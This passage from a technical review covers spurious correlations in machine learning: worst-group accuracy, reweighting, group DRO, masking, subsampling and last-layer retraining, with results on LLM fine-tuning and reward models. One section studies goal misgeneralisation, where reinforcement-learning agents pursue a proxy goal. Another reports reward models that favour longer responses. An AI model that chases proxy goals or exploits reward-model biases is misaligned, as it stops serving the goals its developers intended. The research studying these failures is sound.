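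Hill and colleagues also tested whether the refitted layers behaved like max-margin classifiers. The layers had not converged to the max-margin solution even after ten times the usual number of training steps. On Waterbirds, the correlation between a group's smallest margin and its test accuracy was below 0.3. The max-margin classifier is therefore a poor description of last layers trained for the usual time, although small weights may still influence what the rest of the network learns.

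Evidence from tabular data also suggests that networks can hold useful information they do not use. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* describes a small correction to the outputs of an ERM network whose features stay fixed. The correction raised worst-group accuracy by 6.1 points from 72.1% on intensive-care records, but by only 0.9 points on heart-patient records, where ERM already scored 93.3%.

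Kim and colleagues traced the problem in TabPFN to how it uses its labelled rows. TabPFN predicts a new row's label by assigning an attention weight to each labelled row and adding up the weights for each label. In their simulation with p = 0.9, 97% of the attention for the median test row from a majority group went to labelled rows from its own group, compared with only 23% for the median minority row. After they adjusted 0.016% of the model's parameters, leaving its representations unchanged, the minority figure rose to 56%.

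Some of the failure lies deeper in the network. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that strongly affect accuracy on minority training examples but barely affect it on majority ones. This fits earlier evidence from Waterbirds that ERM memorises more in the minority context.

### Language models and reward models

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They added a spurious pattern to either 10% or 90% of the training data and tested on a wider range of examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good responses, so it is a form of ERM. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also learn from responses that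 people or programs have rejected. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models, first with 10% of the training data affected and then with 90%.

| Task | Spurious pattern | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | The right response is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 30.9% → 28.4% |
| Questions about a passage | The answer is never near the start | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.2% → 29.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% |
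| Questions about a passage | Right answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 30.4% → 31.7% | 31.1% → 30.2% |
| Questions about a passage | Right answers contain a set word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 31.1% → 30.6% | 30.5% → 30.7% |
| Arithmetic | Right answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 80.0% → 75.1% | 78.7% → 77.9% |
| Arithmetic | Right answers contain a set word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 80.2% → 80.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
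| Following instructions | Responses draw on three set words | 38.5% → 32.9% | 38.4% → 39.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% |

Accuracy fell by more than five points in four of these 21 comparisons and rose by more than five points in one. Two further instruction tasks were too hard to be informative, with accuracy near zero in most runs.

The training average plausibly explains both the large falls and the flat results. If the right response to 90% of the training questions is "no answer", a model that cannot reliably detect whether a passage contains the answer does better on average by declining to answer. That habit lowers accuracy when most questions do have answers. But a model that learns to include a date or a particular word can still give the right answer. Correct arithmetic also gives the right result in every training example, even if all the results are small, so the restricted range does not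 force a choice between two rules.

The link to the linear model is only an analogy. Shuieh and colleagues did not measure accuracy separately on affected and unaffected examples, and the patterns they studied do not reverse between two contexts. They tested only two shares, too few to show where a fall begins.

Reward models provide some evidence that the mix is not the only cause. A reward model learns from pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer, and developers use its scores to train a language model. People often prefer longer responses, so length can stand in for quality. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that reward models still favoured longer responses when trained on preference data balanced by length, although the linear model would give no weight to a feature that points the right way exactly half the time.

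The training records suggest that length was easy to learn. The reward models were most confident on pairs where people preferred the longer response, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where people preferred the shorter one. This resembles the way gradient descent learns an easy feature early, but in the earlier calculations that effect also vanishes at p = 0.5. Something else must therefore contribute, perhaps a remaining link between length and quality in some kinds of response.

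### Agents trained where two goals coincide

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives two conditions for it. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some other goal must correlate with the intended one in training but diverge from it elsewhere.

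Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied how often two goals required different behaviour during training. In one of their games, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training levels, the majority context, the cheese is in the top left corner, so going to the corner usually earns the reward too. They varied the share of levels with the cheese elsewhere, 1 − p, from 0.001% to 10%, and then tested the agents only on levels of that kind.

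With standard training, the agents went to the corner until the minority share reached about 10%. The threshold was also about 10% in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy, whereas the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, a minority share of about 1% was enough for the agents to learn to seek the cheese. In an earlier experiment with CoinRun, a platform game, 2% was enough, but the experiment did not include smaller positive shares.

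In the cheese games, the agent can see the cheese, and going to it is the best policy in every level, so an agent that maximised its average reward exactly would do so at any p below one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore consider agents that are only approximately optimal. If the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal has an average reward at most 1 − p below the best. When training only gets within ε of the best average, such an agent is a possible result if 1 − p is no larger than ε. The theorem does not give the probability that training produces it.

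These experiments also bear on whether the proportion or the number of minority examples matters. The training program generated new levels throughout, so an agent kept seeing new minority levels for as long as it trained. At a minority share of 1%, the agents in the corner game still learned the wrong goal. Much longer training made the agents in the dish game only slightly more robust. A shortage of distinct examples is therefore unlikely to explain the failure at that share, and slow learning from rare levels is a better explanation. The comparison with the four-point example is again an analogy, because an agent's actions determine what it sees and Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured reward rather than the weight on each feature.

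## What changing the weights, the data or the available information does

If a model relies on a spurious feature because training minimises the average loss, reweighting that average should help even with unlimited data. If the cause is limited data, reweighting may do nothing, while removing majority examples could help. The effect of each intervention is therefore also evidence about the cause. The Gaussian model gives the expected results with unlimited data.

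### Six ways to train the same linear classifier

The table uses m = 1 and γ = 0.1, as before.

| Training method | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average on an even mix | Context labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM as p approaches one | 99.95% | 38.8% | 69.4% | None |
| Equal weight on each context | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | In training |
| Worst-context training | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | In training |
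| Core feature x₁ only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | None, if the core feature is known |
| Separate classifier for each context | 99.95% | 85.3% | 92.6% | In training and deployment |
| x₂ masked in the minority context only | 99.95% | 84.1% | 92.0% | In training and deployment |

Equal weighting replaces p and 1 − p with one half each. This has the same effect as training at p = 0.5, where the two signals in x₂ cancel and the reliance ratio k is zero.

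Worst-context training minimises the higher of the two risks and ignores their average. Group DRO does this for groups, and Ghosal and colleagues use the name conDRO for a version whose groups also distinguish the contexts. To see why it gives k = 0, take the logarithm of the exponential loss in each context, with no weight on the cue:

majority: −m(w₁ + w₂) + (w₁² + γw₂²)/2

minority: −m(w₁ − w₂) + (w₁² + w₂²/γ)/2.

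The two lines are equal at w₂ = 0. A positive w₂ adds mw₂ + w₂²/(2γ) to the minority line, and a negative one adds m|w₂| + γw₂²/2 to the majority line. Either change raises the higher of the two losses, so the best w₂ is zero for any w₁. This result is the same for every training mix because the argument does not depend on the majority share p.

Equal weighting and worst-context training give the same result here only because x₂ is as misleading in one context as it is helpful in the other. They would differ in the two-valued example if the context-dependent feature were right 95% of the time in the majority context and 70% in the minority one, and the core feature were right 80% of the time in both. With equal weights, the context-dependent feature is right 82.5% of the time on average, so the trained model uses it and is 95% accurate in the majority context and 70% in the minority one.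 Worst-context training produces a model that uses the core feature and is 80% accurate in both.

Invariance training looks for features that relate to the label in the same way in every context. Ghosal and colleagues model it as ERM restricted to x₁, which gives 84.1% accuracy in both contexts. This model assumes the method has already found the invariant feature, which is usually the difficult part.

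The last two methods in the table let the classifier use x₂ where it helps. Masking sets x₂ to zero in the minority context, both in training and in deployment. Under the exponential loss with unbounded weights, the majority loss is lowest at w₁ = m and w₂ = m/γ. The minority loss now depends only on w₁ and is also lowest at w₁ = m. Unlike reweighting, which only changes the balance between two conflicting contexts, masking makes the same weights best for both, so training reaches them at every p.

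The accuracy that Ghosal and colleagues publish for masking is much lower. Their formula for the minority context is

Φ( m / √(1 + 1/γ³) ),

which gives 51.3%. It removes the mean of x₂ but leaves its variance of 1/γ, and the large weight on x₂ then amplifies that noise. A mask that sets x₂ to zero, as in their own training objective, removes the noise as well. The accuracy is then Φ(m), or 84.1%, so correcting the formula makes their method look better.

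Masking and separate classifiers both need to identify the context of each new example. If a context detector is right 90% of the time, masking gives

majority: 0.9 × 99.95% + 0.1 × 84.1% = 98.4%

minority: 0.9 × 84.1% + 0.1 × 38.8% = 79.6%.

A detector with that accuracy would therefore lower accuracy in the minority context by 4.5 points, but masking would still be far more accurate in the majority context than using the core feature alone.

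### The costs with limited data

Ignoring x₂ everywhere lowers accuracy in the majority context by about 16 points. The model discards useful evidence even when the context is obvious.

Separate classifiers keep that evidence but split the data. The minority classifier learns from only (1 − p)n examples, although the majority examples contain the same information about x₁. Ghosal and colleagues prove upper bounds on the gap between training and test loss in the minority context. The bound for separate classifiers is 1/√(1 − p) times the bound for masking, or 10 times at p = 0.99. The actual gaps could differ by less, because these are only upper bounds.

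A direct calculation gives a sense of the size. Let the core feature be a vector of 100 numbers, and suppose a classifier finds the direction that separates the labels by averaging y × x₁ over N training examples. Its accuracy is roughly

Φ( m² / √(m² + 100/N) ).

With 10,000 examples at p = 0.99, only 100 come from the minority context. A classifier trained on those alone reaches about 76% accuracy, while one trained on all 10,000 reaches 84%. With unlimited data, a separate minority classifier would gain 1.2 points by using x₂ in reverse, but with 100 examples it scores about 8 points lower.

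In simulations with 100 training examples, Ghosal and colleagues found that separate classifiers did poorly for this reason. Worst-context training also did badly, because it memorised noise in the few minority examples. Masking's accuracy stayed closer to the level it reaches with unlimited data.

Weighting the contexts equally uses every example, but a few minority examples carry half the weight, which makes the result noisier. The standard formula for the effective number of examples gives 4p(1 − p)n, or 19% of the data at p = 0.95 and 4% at p = 0.99. Discarding majority examples until the contexts are the same size leaves 2(1 − p)n, or 10% and 2% at the same values of p. By this measure, weighting should always be better than discarding.

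### Discarding majority examples

In overparameterised models, the order is reversed. Sagawa and colleagues tested subsampling, which randomly removes examples until every group is as small as the smallest. This left only 3.4% of the CelebA training images and 4.6% of the Waterbirds images.

| Training on CelebA | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, smallest model (the best reweighted one) | 11.3% | 25.6% |
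| Subsampling, overparameterised model | 11.1% | 15.1% |

With subsampling, unlike with reweighting, larger models did better in the worst group as well as on average.

Subsampling works where reweighting fails because it changes the number of examples a model must memorise. The simulated dataset had 3,000 examples at p = 0.9. A model that relies on the spurious feature must memorise about 300 exceptions, while one that relies on the core feature, which is right about 84% of the time, must memorise at least 480. Subsampling to 600 examples leaves 300 exceptions to the spurious feature but only about 95 to the core feature.

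Both methods give the groups equal weight in the training average, which removes the average's bias towards the spurious feature. The large difference between the methods in overparameterised models must therefore have another cause, and how much the model has to memorise is a good explanation.

### Refitting the last layer

Last-layer retraining keeps the features that ERM learned and corrects how the network weights them. It needs only a small extra dataset, which Kirichenko and colleagues balance by group.

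Weighting the loss can work at this stage even though it fails for the whole network. The last layer has far fewer parameters, and the network has not seen the new examples, so it usually cannot fit them all exactly. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the best weight for two Gaussian classes of unequal size under squared loss. If the last layer receives d features and trains on n examples, the loss on the rarer class should be multiplied by

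(2 × share of common class − d/n) / (2 × share of rare class − d/n).

When n is much larger than d, the best weight is the usual one, the common class's share divided by the rare class's share. With less data, the weight has to be larger. If the rare class makes up 20% of the examples and d/n is 0.2, the best weight is 7, whereas the ratio of shares is 4. Once d/n reaches twice the rare class's share, no finite weight makes the two error rates equal.

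The equations also give the error in the worse class. With a signal strength of 2 and the same shares, this error is 9.4% without weighting, 5.6% with a weight of 4 and 5.5% with a weight of 7. In this example, a weight of 4 therefore gives nearly all the benefit. Discarding examples from the common class gives 9.1%, only slightly better than no weighting. These results are consistent with the effective sample sizes above, which are 64% of the data for the best weighting and 40% for discarding.

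Stromberg and colleagues' theory covers rare classes. They say that weights on other subsets fit their framework, but they do not work out the case of conflicting contexts. In their CelebA experiment, where 21% of the faces had straight hair, the best weight rose as the number of retraining images fell.

Some retraining methods seem to improve worst-group accuracy without any group labels. Hill and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to hidden balancing. One such method, automatic feature reweighting, weights each held-out example in proportion to e^(−as), where s is the probability that the ERM network assigns to the correct label and a is a setting. It also corrects for class size. With a = 3.3, an example at s = 0.05 counts about 19 times as much as one at s = 0.95. This is enough to offset a majority share of 0.95 if minority examples are the ones the network gets wrong.

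Balancing the classes can have a similar effect. In the CelebA training set, discarding non-blond faces until the two classes are the same size would raise the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. The ratio of blond women to blond men would stay the same, so this helps less than balancing the groups.

Hill and colleagues first suspected a different mechanism, in which the features of all training examples in a class collapse to a single point that the majority determines. They checked for this collapse on four datasets, and it did not seem to occur within the usual training time.

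### Inferring the contexts from mistakes

When nobody has recorded the contexts, a method can try to recover them. The tree-building method in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* trains a classifier, then sends correctly classified examples to an "easy" branch and the rest to a "hard" one. It then trains further output layers to predict both the class and the branch. A new example gets the class of whichever branch scores highest, so the method approximates a separate classifier for each context.

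This works only if the mistakes come mainly from the minority context. Suppose the first classifier follows the spurious feature except for a fraction ε of the examples in each context. The minority's share of its mistakes is then

(1 − ε)(1 − p) / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)].

With ε = 0.02, minority examples make up 72% of the mistakes at p = 0.95 but only 33% at p = 0.99. They are the majority only when ε is smaller than 1 − p. Mistakes therefore become a weaker signal of which examples are in the minority as the minority becomes rarer, which is also when ERM most needs correcting.

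On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land. The table compares the method with others, whose results all come from earlier work.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 63.3% | 97.3% | 40.3% | 95.7% |
| Easy and hard branches | None | 88.0% | 92.8% | 86.1% | 88.4% |
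| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 92.1% | 96.7% | 86.9% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 90.7% | 92.7% | 89.3% | 92.8% |

The method recovers most of the benefit of group labels on these two datasets, but it lowers average accuracy somewhat. It barely helped on a set of skin-lesion images and on a digit task where one digit was rare, and ERM already did well on both.

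Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, infer the contexts from distances. They take the average of each class in feature space and look for examples that lie closer to the other class's average. In their model, the core feature is ±1 and the spurious one is ±B, and this test separates the contexts exactly when

B²(2p − 1) > 1.

The same condition determines whether gradient descent misclassifies the minority examples at first. At p = 0.75, this happens only if B exceeds 1.41. If the two features are equally strong, the condition is never met for p below one, because the minority examples stay on the correct side of the decision boundary. The model may still rely on the spurious feature enough to misclassify new examples in which that feature is unusually strong.

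Kim and colleagues cluster TabPFN's internal representations within each class and treat the clusters as groups. They then use group DRO to train the few parameters that control attention to the labelled rows. Averaged over five tabular benchmarks, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, and mean group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 79.3%.

In a control experiment, training the same parameters on the same data by ERM gave a worst-group accuracy of 47.3%. Training almost the whole model gave 48.0% with ERM and 69.0% with group DRO. The gain therefore came from the objective, not from the extra training or the choice of parameters.

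Using inferred groups can also make a model worse. On census data from Massachusetts, TabPFN's worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9% after adaptation. It rose by about 10 points in Arizona and 8 in Michigan, where the original scores were lower.

### Annotating features

Ghosal and colleagues ask annotators to mark which features matter in individual examples, so the annotators don't have to define the contexts. Only a fraction of the training data needs these annotations, because a first model learns from them to predict the relevant features of the other examples. A second model then learns the task with the irrelevant features masked or randomised.

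Experiments tested this in three settings. In Corrupted Waterbirds, about 5% of images have blurred and cropped birds. The worst-group measure puts obscured and clear birds in separate groups.

| Method | Information used in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Labels only | 67% |
| Group DRO | Bird and background groups | 60% |
| conDRO | The same groups, plus whether each bird is obscured | 73% |
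| Masking with true contexts | Whether each bird is obscured | 73% |
| Feature annotation | Annotations on 10% of images | 72.8% |

Group DRO did worse than ERM here, although it is one of the best methods on the original Waterbirds. It probably learned to ignore the background, which is the best remaining evidence when the bird is obscured. Adding the context to the group definitions raised Group DRO's score by 13 points. The annotation method was no more accurate than conDRO, but it needed much less labelling.

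Noisy MountainCar tests imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions. The task is to drive a simulated car up a slope, and the best action depends on which way the car is moving. The researchers added noise to the car's measured velocity in some positions, where the previous action helps to reveal which way the car is moving. Elsewhere the previous action is a spurious feature, because a model that repeats it matches the expert most of the time but drives badly.

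| Method | Reward (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Imitation without the previous action | −170.4 |
| Imitation with the previous action | −194.0 |
| Learning which inputs cause the expert's actions | −188.3 |
| Collecting more data where the model is uncertain | −195.2 |
| conDRO with true contexts | −188.3 |
| Feature annotation on 10% of the data | −139.5 |

The improvement over the next best method is about 31 points, compared with reported spreads of 10 and 14. Using the previous action selectively worked better than always using it or always ignoring it, as the theory predicts. conDRO failed even with the true contexts. The researchers suggest that a low loss on the expert's data does not ensure a high reward when the model is driving. The model's actions change which situations it encounters, so this experiment involves more than a shift in the mix of contexts.

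The third test used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. A model predicts the path of a self-driving car, using the other road users as features. In some scenes, people had already marked which road users mattered. The researchers deleted every road user marked as irrelevant and measured the average distance between the true path and the closest predicted path.

| Training | Error |
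|---|---|
| Standard | 0.817 |
| Deleting road users at random | 0.815 |
| Deleting irrelevant road users in annotated scenes only | 0.801 |
| Deleting predicted irrelevant road users in all scenes | 0.774 |

The error fell by about 5%, even though the model that predicted relevance was right only 84.9% of the time. Random deletion had almost no effect, so the gain depends on knowing which road users to delete. But the test scenes had the same kind of deletion as the training scenes, so the result is better evidence that the driving model stopped relying on irrelevant cars than that it would drive better in ordinary traffic. The experiment had no defined contexts or majority share, so it provides little evidence of how the benefit would change with p.

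### Which intervention fits which cause

| Cause of the reliance | Interventions that address it | What must be known |
|---|---|---|
| The training average, with contexts that the input does not reveal | Different weights, worst-context training or removing the feature | The context of each training example, or which feature is core |
| The training average, with a model that cannot change how it uses a feature | Separate classifiers, masking or a more flexible model | The context of each new example |
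| Limited data | Subsampling, more minority examples or a refitted last layer | The contexts of enough examples to make a balanced set |
| The path of training | Longer training, another optimiser, equal weights or a refitted last layer | Sometimes nothing; otherwise the contexts |

Equal weighting appears under two causes because it can help before training has converged. In the four-point example, weighting the contexts equally removes the push towards the spurious feature at every step, so training follows the max-margin direction from the start.

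The right weights depend on the mix of contexts in deployment, so they are not always equal. *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling* (Shen and Zhao, 2025) uses the standard result that training minimises the deployment loss if each example is weighted by its probability in deployment divided by its probability in training. For a mix shift, where the majority context's share is p in training and q in deployment, the weights are q/p for the majority context and (1 − q)/(1 − p) for the minority one. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.8, they are 0.84 and 4. The same weights apply to a validation set used to choose between models.

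Shen and Zhao argue that a mismatch between the training objective and the test mix explains why robust methods often have lower average accuracy than ERM. In the two-valued example without a cue, for instance, equal weighting selects the core feature, which is right 80% of the time on any mix. If deployment has q = 0.9, following the context-dependent feature would be right 86% of the time, so someone who expects that mix loses 6 percentage points of accuracy by weighting the contexts equally. Worst-context training can be done without knowing q. It has the same loss at q = 0.9 but protects against a change in the mix.

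No training method can determine from the labelled examples alone whether such protection is needed. At p = 0.9 in that example, the context-dependent feature matches the label 86% of the time overall. A single context in which the feature is right 86% of the time would produce the same distribution of features and labels. Relying on the feature is safe if there is only one context, but harmful if there are two and the minority context becomes common. Methods that infer contexts need an extra assumption, such as that a model learns spurious features first. Otherwise the information must come from recorded contexts, annotations, neighbouring examples or knowledge of where people will use the model.
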